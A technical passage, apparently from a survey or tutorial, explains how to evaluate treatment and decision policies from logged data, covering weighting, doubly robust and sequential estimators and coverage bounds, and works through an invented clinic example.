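where f̂ is an outcome model fitted for this purpose. The analyst scores each candidate by its average squared distance from ỹ. Random noise in ỹ inflates every candidate's score by the same expected amount, so the ranking can be right even though the scores are too high. *Counterfactual Cross-Validation* (2019) makes a similar point, that selecting a model doesn't require knowing its true error. The noise still matters in practice. For a severe untreated patient in the clinic, f̂ might miss by 0.5, which the formula multiplies to 10, on a scale where no effect can exceed 1.

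No model selection method has proved best in general. Curth and van der Schaar found that the best method depended on the data and the candidate models. Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues also found no overall winner in a large benchmark (*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, 2022). They say that cross-validation has no perfect analogue for causal effects.

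Researchers often test effect models on partly simulated data, where they know both outcomes for every patient. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods on 112 such datasets and five real ones. On the simulated data, the method that estimated individual effects most accurately came only 10th to 13th, on average, by measures of whether it put the people who would benefit most at the top. The two kinds of measure reward different things, and the ranking measures are noisy, so this result doesn't show that accuracy is the wrong goal. A more worrying finding for anyone relying on benchmarks is that rankings of methods on simulated data did not carry over to real data, even with the same measure. Simple methods built on strong predictive models did consistently well.

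Researchers also disagree about what to use instead. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) suggests discarding models that predict outcomes very badly, then choosing the remaining model whose recommended policy has the highest estimated value. Curth and van der Schaar left criteria based on policy value out of their comparison, partly because an earlier study had found them worse than other criteria even at finding the policy with the highest value.

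A randomised trial allows a firmer check because the difference in outcomes between its two arms gives the average effect for any group. An analyst can take the participants with a predicted effect of about 10 points and check whether their outcomes differ by about 10 points between arms. In *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose groups. They sort participants by predicted effect, add up the prediction errors in that order and test whether the running total moves further from zero than expected by chance. They note that predicted effects can be calibrated even when the predicted risks are not, as with Model B.

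*Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) groups trial participants by their estimated propensity in the observational data, and so compares predictions with trial results specifically for the kinds of patient whom doctors seldom treated. An experiment may still test only part of a prediction. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), models trained on observational data ranked groups of users by effect size in the same order as an experiment did, but the data were not suitable for testing whether the sizes were right.

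### Prediction intervals for actions not taken

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, a popular way to construct one, measures a model's errors on held-out cases and sets the width so that the interval would have contained 90% of those outcomes. It needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but new cases must resemble the held-out ones.

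In a decision log, the held-out cases for action a are those where the logger chose a. Suppose the clinic's prediction intervals for untreated patients contain the outcomes of 91% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. Severe patients make up only 1.3% of the untreated rows, so coverage in those rows is 90%, as intended. If the clinic treated nobody, coverage would be 75%.

In 2021, Lei and Candès proposed a correction that weights each held-out error by its inverse propensity. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the idea to policies whose chosen action varies by case. The extended method calibrates on the records where the logged action matches the policy's choice and weights them to represent all cases.

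These methods work on a fixed set of records. The problem is harder when a program keeps adjusting its intervals while it makes decisions, because each decision determines which outcome it learns from. A standard adaptive method widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. Over a long run, about 90% of the outcomes of the actions taken will fall inside their intervals, however the program chooses its actions. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee can hold even when the intervals fail badly for the same actions evaluated across all cases.

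A constructed example has two kinds of case and two actions, and the logger's choice depends on the kind of case. A method that calibrates each action on its own logged errors settles on the wrong interval width, and more data doesn't correct it. In one simulation, where the lowest propensity was 0.001, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only about 42% of one action's outcomes across all cases.

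When the program takes action a and the outcome falls outside the interval, the proposed method counts 1/π0(a|x) misses instead of one, so a miss on an action with a 5% propensity counts as 20. A doubly robust version also models the probability of a miss. The table gives results from a simulation with five actions and a 90% target.

| Method | Interval coverage for actions taken | Gap from 90% across all cases | Width relative to ideal |
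| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adaptive | 90.0% | 23.3 points | 72% |
| Weighted | 96.9% | 2.5 points | 101% |
| Doubly robust | 97.0% | 2.1 points | 102% |
| Ideal, using every action's outcome | 97.3% | 0.03 points | 100% |

When scored on the logged data, the standard method looks perfect and the better methods look too cautious. The logger in this simulation tended to choose each action where its outcome was easier to predict, so intervals wide enough for all cases contained more than 90% of the logged outcomes.

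The weighted method needs correct propensities. When Qiao and colleagues gave it equal propensities for all actions in another simulation, its gap rose to 25 points, the same as the standard method's, while the doubly robust version's gap was 3 points. On data from an online fashion shop and from the stock market, the standard method's gap was only 2 to 3 points, and weighting made little difference. The size of the problem therefore depends on how strongly the logger's choices relate to the outcomes. The weighted method also needs every action to have some minimum probability. Its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the product of that minimum and the number of decisions, so an action with a 1% minimum needs about ten times as many decisions as one with a 10% minimum for the same accuracy.

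Prediction intervals can reach their target coverage on average and still miss it for particular kinds of patient. In *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) used simulations to test intervals meant to contain each individual's treatment effect 90% of the time. Coverage for one existing method was 94.5% overall but only 62.3% in the worst tenth of cases, grouped by their characteristics. For Lei and Candès's method, it was 87.3% overall and 57.9% in the worst tenth.

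Delbianco and Tohmé instead calibrate each interval on records similar to the patient's, which raised the worst-group figure to 98% with intervals of similar length. A 90% interval for the outcome of one action requires the equivalent of at least nine closely similar records with that action. With fewer, the method returns an infinitely wide interval, as it did for 4.7% of the simulated cases.

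## Estimating how a different policy would have performed

A clinic considering a new policy needs to estimate that policy's value, V(π). It can predict the unobserved outcomes, reweight the logged outcomes, or combine the two approaches. These methods resemble those for scoring a model, with each patient's outcome in place of the model's squared error, and they rely on the same three conditions.

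### One log, several estimates

The invented clinic has 10,000 records and is considering a policy of treating nobody. Suppose its patients had these average health scores:

| Patients | Logged action | Records | Average score | Weight under "treat nobody" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | treated | 400 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mild | untreated | 7,600 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Severe | treated | 1,900 | 0.7 | 0 |
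| Severe | untreated | 100 | 0.3 | 20 |

Under current practice, the average score is 0.856. If the clinic treated nobody, the average would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The untreated patients in the log average 0.89, so a simple comparison would make treating nobody look better than current practice, although it is worse.

The outcome-model method, often called the direct method, predicts every patient's outcome under the target policy and averages the predictions:

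outcome model = (1/n) Σi Σa π(a|xi) f(xi,a)

With a correct model, the estimated value is 0.78. Treatment does nothing for mild patients and adds 0.4 to the scores of severe ones, but a regression that assumes the same effect for everyone estimates that effect as 0.08. It then predicts a score of 0.604 for a severe patient without treatment, instead of 0.3, and the estimated value rises to 0.838.

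This method works best when the outcome is easy to predict and the propensities are unknown or very small. Its failures are easy to miss because even a wrong estimate may vary little from sample to sample. An analyst can look for them by checking the average prediction error on held-out rows with the rare action and by trying a more flexible model.

Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of outcomes:

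weighting = (1/n) Σi wi yi

The mild untreated patients stand in for 8,000 people and the severe ones for 2,000, so the estimate is (8,000 × 0.9 + 2,000 × 0.3) / 10,000 = 0.78. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, give its variance as

(1/n) { E[w²σ²(x,a)] + Var[w E(Y | x,a)] }

where σ²(x,a) is the variance of outcomes within a state-action pair, and the averages are over the logging policy's choices. Both terms grow with the square of the weights. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of the clinic's groups, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.007. Weighting is a good choice when a program recorded the propensities and the target policy resembles the logging policy. When it fails, the interval is usually wide, a few rows dominate the total, or the average weight is far from 1.

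The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

self-normalised = Σi wi yi / Σi wi

Suppose that, by chance, the doctors left 120 severe patients untreated instead of 100. The weights then add up to 10,400. If every patient scored 1, ordinary weighting would give an impossible average of 1.04, while the self-normalised estimate would be exactly 1. But self-normalising doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. With the clinic's actual scores, ordinary weighting gives 0.792 and self-normalising gives 0.762, which is slightly further from the true value of 0.78. Extra patients distort the ordinary estimate in proportion to their scores, but they distort the self-normalised estimate in proportion to how far their scores are from the average. The self-normalised estimate is therefore safer when all outcomes are well above zero.

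Self-normalisation can also hide a gap in coverage. If the log had no severe untreated patients, the self-normalised estimate would be 0.9, the average for mild patients. The analyst should therefore check the average weight, which would be 0.8 here, before dividing by it.

Weight capping replaces any weight above a limit c with c:

capped weighting = (1/n) Σi min(wi, c) yi

Capping the weights reduces the influence of single rows but introduces bias. With a cap of 5, the clinic's estimate falls to 0.735. Capping and then self-normalising gives 0.865, which makes treating nobody look better than current practice, because the capped weights give severe patients almost no influence on the average. Capping is reasonable when a few extreme weights make the estimate unstable and the decision stays the same across a range of caps. A steady drift in the estimate as the cap rises (here 0.735 at 5,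 0.75 at 10 and 0.78 at 20) is a sign of bias.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and adds their weighted errors:

doubly robust = (1/n) Σi { Σa π(a|xi) f(xi,a) + wi [yi − f(xi,ai)] }

With the faulty regression, the first part is 0.838 and the correction is −0.058, so the estimate is 0.78, which is the right answer. With a correct outcome model, the standard error would be about 0.003, less than half that of weighting alone. Agarwal and Kakade advise fitting the outcome model on one half of the data and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging, so that the model doesn't predict outcomes it was fitted to.

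| Estimator | 100 severe untreated patients | 120 severe untreated patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome model with one treatment effect | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Weighting | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.780 | 0.762 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.735 | 0.738 |
| Capped at 5 and self-normalised | 0.865 | 0.858 |
| Doubly robust with the same outcome model | 0.780 | 0.768 |

The doubly robust estimator is usually the best default if the analyst has a credible model of either the outcomes or the propensities. In this example, however, nearly all of its correction comes from 100 patients. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out that if no logged action matches the target policy, the correction is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the outcome model. The number of matching rows should therefore appear beside the estimate.

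### Capping and the 39 tests at Criteo

Companies that run websites can check these methods against live experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to its current system or a new one and compares the results. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) reports such a check using 39 A/B tests from Criteo, a company that recommends products in online advertisements. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, the researchers used the existing system's log to estimate how many more clicks the new system would get, then compared the estimate with the live result.

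An action in this log is a ranked list of products, so the number of possible actions is enormous and the weights can be extreme. In one test, the researchers looked for a cap on the weights that would let them detect a 1% improvement. The cap had to be below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias in the worst case. They used 100, which meant giving up the guarantee on bias.

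A weight is large when the new policy chooses an action much more often than the old one did. Those actions are the changes that the new policy is meant to test. With a cap of 100, an action with a weight of 1,000 keeps only a tenth of its contribution to the estimate. The total loss is

Eπ[ Y × (1 − min(w,c)/w) ]

averaged over what the new policy would do. If outcomes can't be negative, this loss is small only when the capped actions are rare or bring in few clicks. A successful new policy therefore loses the most credit. If the outcome were a harm, such as death, the bias would run the other way, and capping would make an unfamiliar treatment look safer than it is.

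Self-normalising compensates for capping on average, but it can fail when a policy affects groups of customers differently. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 units each, while the rest bring in 1 unit each. A new policy shows registered customers better deals and raises this to 12 units each for that group. Capping keeps 70% of the weight on registered customers and all of the weight on the others.

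| Calculation | Estimated average |
| --- | --- |
| Old policy, true value | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| New policy, true value | 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 |
| New policy, capped | 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.74 |
| New policy, capped and self-normalised | 1.74 / 0.97 = 1.79 |

The company would reject an improvement. Dividing by 0.97 spreads the missing weight over all customers, although all of it came from the most valuable ones. Normalising within each group fixes this by dividing the registered customers' total of 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 by 0.1 × 0.7, which gives 12 again.

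Gilotte and colleagues tried two versions of this idea. One grouped users by how likely they were to click. The other made a separate correction for each state by sampling actions from the new policy to find how much of its weight the cap removed.

| Estimator | Correlation with live result | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
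| Capped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped and self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalised for each state | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The best estimator missed far fewer improvements, which matters because a company may never test an idea that looks bad offline. But almost half of the improvements it predicted were not real, so it was useful for choosing what to test but not for replacing the test. With only 39 tests, the correlations are also uncertain, at −0.15 ± 0.35 for the capped estimator and 0.49 ± 0.13 for the best one.

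The comparison left out uncapped weighting because its intervals were too wide to support any decision. It also left out the doubly robust estimator, which reduces variance by subtracting a model's prediction from each outcome. Users click on roughly one advertisement in a thousand, so even an accurate model predicts a probability near 0.001 for an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and subtracting this prediction removes very little of the variance.

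### Newer comparisons with A/B tests

Some recent research uses logged probabilities to improve live tests. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) concludes that off-policy estimates cannot generally replace A/B tests, but it also shows that the usual analysis of an A/B test is less precise than it could be. If a company tests two identical policies, the difference between the two groups' averages is still noisy. Using weighting to estimate both policies from one group's data gives a difference of exactly zero, because every weight is 1. The paper combines the two approaches in a method that gains precision when the policies are similar and falls back on the ordinary comparison when they are not.

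An offline estimate can pick the better policy more reliably than a small live test. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) simulated A/B tests using data from a video app, with known preferences of 1,411 users for 3,327 videos. For two fairly similar policies, comparing the groups' averages selected the worse policy in 27.49% of 10,000 trials, while weighting the data from only one policy selected the worse policy in 9.05%.

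Weighting gave a less precise estimate of the new policy's value, but it used the same users to evaluate both policies. If those users happened to watch a lot of video, both estimates were too high, and most of the error disappeared from the difference. This advantage shrinks as the policies diverge and the weights grow. Konishi and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that uses both groups and multiplies each outcome by

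[πA(a|x) − πB(a|x)] / [πA(a|x) + πB(a|x)]

before averaging within each group and adding the two averages. An action that both policies choose equally often gets a multiplier of zero, because it can't contribute to a difference between them. No multiplier can exceed 1 in size, however different the policies are. In the simulations, this estimator reached a 5% error rate with 100 to 200 observations, compared with 350 to 400 for the ordinary comparison. The policies chose at random with known probabilities, so the result doesn't extend to logs of human decisions.

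Other companies look for offline measures that predict live results without estimating a policy's value. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large live experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. One model served several groups of users, with a different balance between offline measures for each group. They found offline measures that moved with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. Such a relationship has to be learned from live tests first, and it might not hold for a very different system.

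### What benchmarks say about the estimators

Benchmarks can test estimators under many more conditions than a company could try on its customers. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compared six estimators on policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as sending an offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. On two datasets with known true values, the median error was 2.9% of the policy's value for the outcome model, 3.0% for the doubly robust estimator, 4.2% for self-normalised weighting and 5.7% for ordinary weighting. On three datasets from randomised trials, the estimators could hardly be told apart because the trials' own estimates were too noisy.

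The ranking of the methods depended on what the analyst knew. When Li supplied the exact propensities, ordinary weighting was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of settings. With estimated propensities, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimator's typical error barely changed. Li also tested a much cruder outcome model. On one dataset with a complicated relation between state and outcome, this raised the outcome-model method's error from 3.6% to 9.9%, making it the worst of the four methods compared. The doubly robust estimator's error rose from 3.7% to 4.9%.

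These results support using the doubly robust estimator by default, although Li tested it only on artificial logs with every propensity above 2%. They also show that inaccurate propensities can make the effective sample size misleading. With exact propensities, a low effective sample size was a fairly good warning that a log would produce a large error. But when Li gave everyone the same estimated propensity, the logs with the highest effective sample sizes produced the largest errors.

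Li found that choosing a policy and evaluating it on the same data is another source of error. An algorithm that searches for the best policy will favour one that happened to do well in that log, so its estimated value will be too high. Splitting the data only for the outcome model made this bias worse. Learning policies on one part of the data and evaluating them on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but this measures how well the learning procedure works rather than the value of the policy fitted to all the data.

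None of this protects against an unrecorded confounder. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of debt collection in which staff can send a message, phone or visit a borrower and offer a discount. Hidden factors, such as how hard a borrower finds it to pay, affect repayment. The simulator can also make these factors affect the choice of action, so that harder cases receive more contact. The table shows the average error in the estimated value of visiting every borrower, in dollars per loan, with standard errors from 20 runs.

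| Estimator | Hidden factors don't affect the action | Hidden factors affect the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly robust, using averages for groups of loans | −1.1 ± 4.8 | −57.5 ± 3.8 |
| Doubly robust, using machine-learning models | −3.9 ± 5.1 | −55.3 ± 3.9 |
| Weighting, using only randomised decisions | −5.3 ± 13.8 | −4.9 ± 14.1 |
| True value | 263.5 | 271.0 |

With hidden influence, the estimates from the full log were about a fifth too low. Visits looked less effective than they were because staff had visited the borrowers who were least likely to pay. Several methods agreed to within a dollar or so, but they would have agreed whether or not they were accurate. The outcome model, weighting and doubly robust estimates are algebraically the same when an analyst uses the same groups to calculate average outcomes and propensities and every group contains the target action. The clinic's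 estimates of 0.78 agree for the same reason.

Using the randomised decisions avoided the large error but made the intervals about three times as wide. The simulated company chose at random for 8% of eligible loans, about 59,000 decisions, but only about 1,300 of those matched any one target policy. When Prado and colleagues held the fitted model fixed, the outcome-model method gave intervals that were too narrow. They were about a dollar wide and contained the true value in about 1% of runs. Refitting the model on each resampled dataset largely corrected this where there was no hidden influence.

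The ranking of policies in the benchmark also depends on how the outcome is defined. Visiting everyone ranked last of four policies on the main score, which subtracts the first discount offered from any later repayment. The same policy ranked first on the cash that borrowers paid, before subtracting the cost of the visits. A company has to decide which measure matters to it, because an estimator can't settle that choice.

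### Weights over a sequence of decisions

When decisions come in series, a whole trajectory has to match the target policy. Its weight is the product of the weights at each step:

W = Πt π(at|xt) / π0(at|xt)

Suppose doctors choose a high dose on half of all days, regardless of what they did before, and the target policy always chooses it. Each day on which a patient received the high dose has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so after 10 such days the patient's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about 10 will have received the high dose every day, and each counts as 1,024 people. After 20 days, the weight exceeds a million, and the log will probably contain no patient who received the high dose every day. Even a ratio of 1.1 at every step produces a weight of 2.6 after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100. This multiplication is why so few patients were usable in the sepsis study described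 earlier.

Per-decision weighting reduces the problem by using the fact that later actions can't affect earlier rewards. It weights the reward at step t only by the actions up to that step:

per-decision = (1/n) Σi Σt γ^(t−1) [ Πs≤t π(as|xs)/π0(as|xs) ] rt

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. In the dosing example, the first day's reward has a weight of 2 and uses about 5,000 patients, the second day's has a weight of 4 and uses about 2,500, and only the tenth day's has the full weight of 1,024. The method helps when rewards arrive throughout the sequence. It does nothing if the only reward is whether the patient survives to the end.

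Fitted Q-evaluation extends the outcome-model method to sequences. It avoids multiplying weights by learning the target policy's future rewards in rounds:

1. The analyst fits a model Q1(x,a) that predicts the immediate reward.
2. For every logged step, the analyst adds to the reward what Q1 predicts for the next state x′ if the target policy chooses there: r + γ Σa′ π(a′|x′) Q1(x′,a′). Fitting a new model to these totals gives Q2, which looks two steps ahead.
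3. The analyst repeats this until the model covers the whole sequence or its predictions settle, and then averages them over the starting states.

The method suits long sequences with good coverage and a flexible model. But a bad prediction for a rare state-action pair becomes part of the data for the next round, so the error can spread to common states. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, explain why a model that can represent the right final answer may still not reach it. Each regression minimises errors over the states in the log, while the stability of the process depends on errors over the states that the target policy would visit. Most guarantees therefore also require that the model can represent the totals in every intermediate round, a condition called Bellman completeness. Predictions that keep growing from round to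 round, or fall outside the range of possible total rewards, are signs of failure.

A further approach compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action. If dπ(x,a) is the share of time the target policy spends on a state-action pair and d0(x,a) is the pair's share of the log, the average reward under the target policy is

E0[ r × dπ(x,a)/d0(x,a) ]

with the average taken over logged steps. In the dosing example, suppose yesterday's dose is all that a doctor needs to know to predict today's reward. From the second day on, a quarter of logged days have a high dose both yesterday and today, while every day under the target policy does. The ratio is therefore 4 on the tenth day, as on the second. About 2,500 patients contribute to the tenth day's estimate instead of 10.

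This saving requires the state to contain everything relevant from the past. If the drug builds up in the body over 10 days and the log records only yesterday's dose, the 2,500 patients are the wrong comparison. Mehrabi and Wager (2024) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* that without such an assumption, the error of even the best method grows exponentially with the number of steps.

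The ratios can still be very large. One of their examples is a queue in which the new policy increases the rate of arrivals. If arrivals go from 50% to 80% of what the staff can handle, a standard queueing model makes a queue of 10 people about 44 times as common as before, and a queue of 20 people nearly 5,000 times as common. Mehrabi and Wager combine the visit ratios with a learned Q in a doubly robust estimator, which starts with the predicted value of the first state and adds weighted errors of the form

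r + γ Σa′ π(a′|x′) Q(x′,a′) − Q(x,a)

Capping the visit ratios kept this estimator stable in the experiments. The cap rises with the amount of data, so the bias it introduces eventually disappears, though sometimes slowly.

The visit ratios also have to be estimated. Van der Laan and Kallus estimate them by repeated fitting, which requires a model that can represent the true ratio but doesn't require Bellman completeness. Where the log lacks coverage, a variant counts rewards only up to the first uncovered state-action pair, which gives a cautious estimate as long as rewards can't be negative.

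### A pretrained estimator

All the methods so far start from scratch with each log. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) instead trained a neural network, InCOPE, on thousands of artificial decision problems for which they could calculate the exact value of every policy. Given a new log and a target policy, InCOPE estimates the policy's value without further training, using how often each state-action pair occurs, what rewards followed and which states came next.

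It was tested on 6,700 combinations of a log and a policy in four simulated settings. The logs were small, with 4 to 160 trajectories each. The table shows average errors, in different units for each setting. One competing method, from *PERRY* (2025), corrects a model's estimate with weighted outcomes from held-out data.

| Estimator | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Intensive care |
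| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-decision weighting, self-normalised | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| State-visit ratios | 0.982 | 2.293 | 13.069 | 0.461 |
| Learned model of rewards and transitions | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| Weighted combination of estimators | 0.985 | 2.279 | 13.200 | 0.482 |
| *PERRY* | 0.990 | 2.083 | 8.578 | 0.361 |
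| InCOPE, trained for one setting | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |
| InCOPE, trained for all four | 0.766 | 0.510 | 0.449 | 0.087 |

The networks trained for one setting had errors 20% to 67% lower than those of the best competing method. Their advantage was clearest when there was little data or the policies were very different. In vehicle dispatch, the learned model of rewards and transitions was almost as accurate as the networks by 24 trajectories. Among the older methods, per-decision weighting did best in three settings, so the supposedly more advanced sequence methods are not a safe choice for very small logs.

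Much of InCOPE's accuracy comes from its training rather than the log. Yu and colleagues trained a version that received no logged data, only the target policy and basic facts about the task. In grid navigation, its error was 0.812, compared with 0.785 for the full version on the same tests. In intensive care, its error was 0.093, compared with 0.072. The log mattered much more for tumour treatment, where removing it raised the error from 0.680 to 1.134, and for dispatch, where the error rose from 0.323 to 1.054.

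Artificial training problems are useful if they resemble the real one but dangerous if they don't. Training the network on problems with random rewards at least doubled its errors in every setting and raised them more than fivefold in two. A hospital would not have the exact values needed to detect such a mismatch. InCOPE also works only with a limited set of distinct states and actions, and the tests did not include unrecorded confounders. For now, it is best used as an additional estimate when a log is small.

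### Choosing an estimator and deciding when to stop

The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. Before looking at any estimates, define the outcome, the smallest improvement worth having and the largest acceptable loss. Set aside data that played no part in designing the policy.
2. If people chose the actions using information that the log omits, don't rely on any estimator that assumes otherwise. Use randomised decisions if the log contains some.
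3. For single decisions, use the doubly robust estimator, with recorded propensities where they exist. For short sequences, add per-decision weighting. For long ones, use fitted Q-evaluation or visit ratios only if the state plausibly contains what matters from the past.
4. Calculate at least one other estimate that could fail for a different reason, such as plain weighting beside a flexible outcome model. Vary the cap and the form of each model.
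5. Resample the data and recalculate the difference between the estimates each time. Two estimates from the same rows share much of their random error, so their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is too large to be chance.

Disagreement between estimates should stop a deployment if they lead to different decisions, or if one of them allows for a loss larger than the acceptable limit. In the clinic, the estimated value of treating nobody is 0.865 with capped and self-normalised weighting, slightly above the 0.856 for current practice, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.78. The clinic should not adopt the policy, and the analyst should trace the gap to the 100 severe untreated patients whose weights the cap reduced. If all the estimates show a worthwhile gain, the next step can be a small randomised trial, provided it would be safe. This applies even when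 the estimates agree, because an unrecorded confounder can bias them all in the same direction.

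## How much coverage generalisation requires

Every method described so far works better when the log contains many examples of what the target policy would do. Theorists have tried to establish how many are enough. Some of their results show that a log can cover states and actions well and still leave a policy's value unknown.

### A bound from the largest importance weight

Multiplying and dividing each term of the target error by the propensity gives

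target error = Σx Σa p(x) π0(a|x) w(x,a) e(x,a) ≤ C × ordinary test error

where w(x,a) is the importance weight and C is its largest value. Squared errors are never negative, so replacing every weight with the largest one can only increase the total. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the same bound for any two distributions. C is infinite if the target policy might take an action that the logger never took.

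The invented clinic's model has an ordinary test error of 0.0124. The bound gives these limits for three policies:

| Target policy | Largest weight | Bound on the error | True error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 20 | 0.248 | 0.058 |
| Treat everyone | 20 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| Current practice, but leave 10% of severe patients untreated | 2 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

For the policy of treating nobody, the bound is more than four times the true error because it multiplies every error by 20, a weight that only severe untreated patients have. Everyone else contributes 0.198 to the bound but only 0.008 to the true error. The bound is exact only when all the error lies where the weight is largest. If the model made errors only on severe untreated patients, the ordinary test error would be 0.0025, and both the bound and the true error would be 0.05.

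The bound is most useful for small changes in policy. Health scores lie between 0 and 1, so no squared error can exceed 1, and with this model the bound is uninformative once the largest weight exceeds 81.

An analyst who only wants a policy's value can replace the largest weight with the average squared weight, as Jiang and Xie note. For the policy of treating nobody, that average is 4.84, the size of the log divided by its effective sample size (10,000 / 2,065). The model's estimate of the policy's value can then be wrong by at most √(4.84 × 0.0124) = 0.245, down from 0.498 with the largest weight.

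### Covering one policy or all of them

Over a sequence of decisions, a new policy also changes which states occur, so the ratio has to compare visits. With dπ and d0 as before for a pair's share of the policy's time and of the log, the concentrability coefficient of π is

Cπ = max over all pairs of dπ(x,a) / d0(x,a)

In the earlier dosing example, this ratio was 4 on the tenth day, compared with a trajectory weight of 1,024.

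Jiang and Xie use the coefficient to limit the error of a learned value function Q. They start from its Bellman error, the gap between Q(x,a) and the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted Q at the next step. If γ is the discount, then

error in the estimated value ≤ [√Cπ / (1 − γ)] × (root-mean-square Bellman error in the log)

With γ = 0.9, a coefficient of 4 and a typical Bellman error of 0.05, the limit is 1, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. For the method analysed, the number of records that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to Cπ.

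In the worst case, every method needs about Cπ records. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare two possible worlds that are identical except that the reward for the pair with the worst coverage is +1 in one and −1 in the other. No method can tell the worlds apart until that pair appears in the log, which takes at least Cπ records on average.

An analyst evaluating one policy needs a low concentrability coefficient only for that policy. Finding the best policy is harder, because an algorithm compares many policies and may choose one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose a log contains one action 10,000 times, with a true success rate of 70%, and 50 other actions four times each, with true success rates of 50%. The best action has a coefficient of 1.02, so its value is easy to estimate. But there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other actions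 succeeded all four times, and an algorithm that picks the highest average would then choose one of those actions.

One remedy is to require coverage of all policies, which means limiting the largest Cπ any policy could have. In this example, the largest would be 2,550. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) points out that this requirement is demanding in a game such as Go, where almost any position can be reached by some policy, so the coefficient grows with the number of positions.

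The alternative is pessimism, which lowers the estimates for actions with few records. Subtracting 1/√(number of records) would reduce a perfect record of four successes from 1 to 0.5, and the well-tested action's estimate only from 0.70 to 0.69. The algorithm would then choose correctly. Pessimistic methods can work when the log covers only the best policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability. The coefficient is 1 if the logging policy is already the best one, as *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. For problems with a limited number of distinct states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) proves that a pessimistic method's shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as

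√(H³ S C* / n)

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, C* the best policy's coefficient and n the number of trajectories. Doubling the length of the sequence therefore raises the data requirement in this guarantee eightfold.

When there are too many states to count, data that covers the best policy may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) explains that judging a learned policy requires data on the states that this policy reaches. In its example, a policy chooses the best action in every logged state, but then reaches a state outside the log and earns nothing.

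### When assumptions replace coverage

The coefficients above treat every state-action pair as separate. A model that assumes some relation between pairs can use data on some pairs to predict others, so it needs less coverage.

Suppose the clinic's doctors had treated every severe patient, so that the largest weight for treating nobody was infinite. An analyst might assume that treatment has the same effect on everyone, and fit

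score = θ1 + θ2 × severe + θ3 × treated

The log still contains mild treated, mild untreated and severe treated patients, and those three groups determine all three parameters. Jiang and Xie give a measure of coverage for such linear models:

feature coverage = φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄

Here φ lists the inputs for one patient (1, severe, treated), φ̄ is its average under the target policy, and Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the log. For the value of treating nobody, the result is 2.5, which is lower than the 4.84 for the original log, which did contain severe untreated patients. For a prediction about one severe untreated patient, the same calculation gives 31, because that prediction relies heavily on the few mild patients who were treated.

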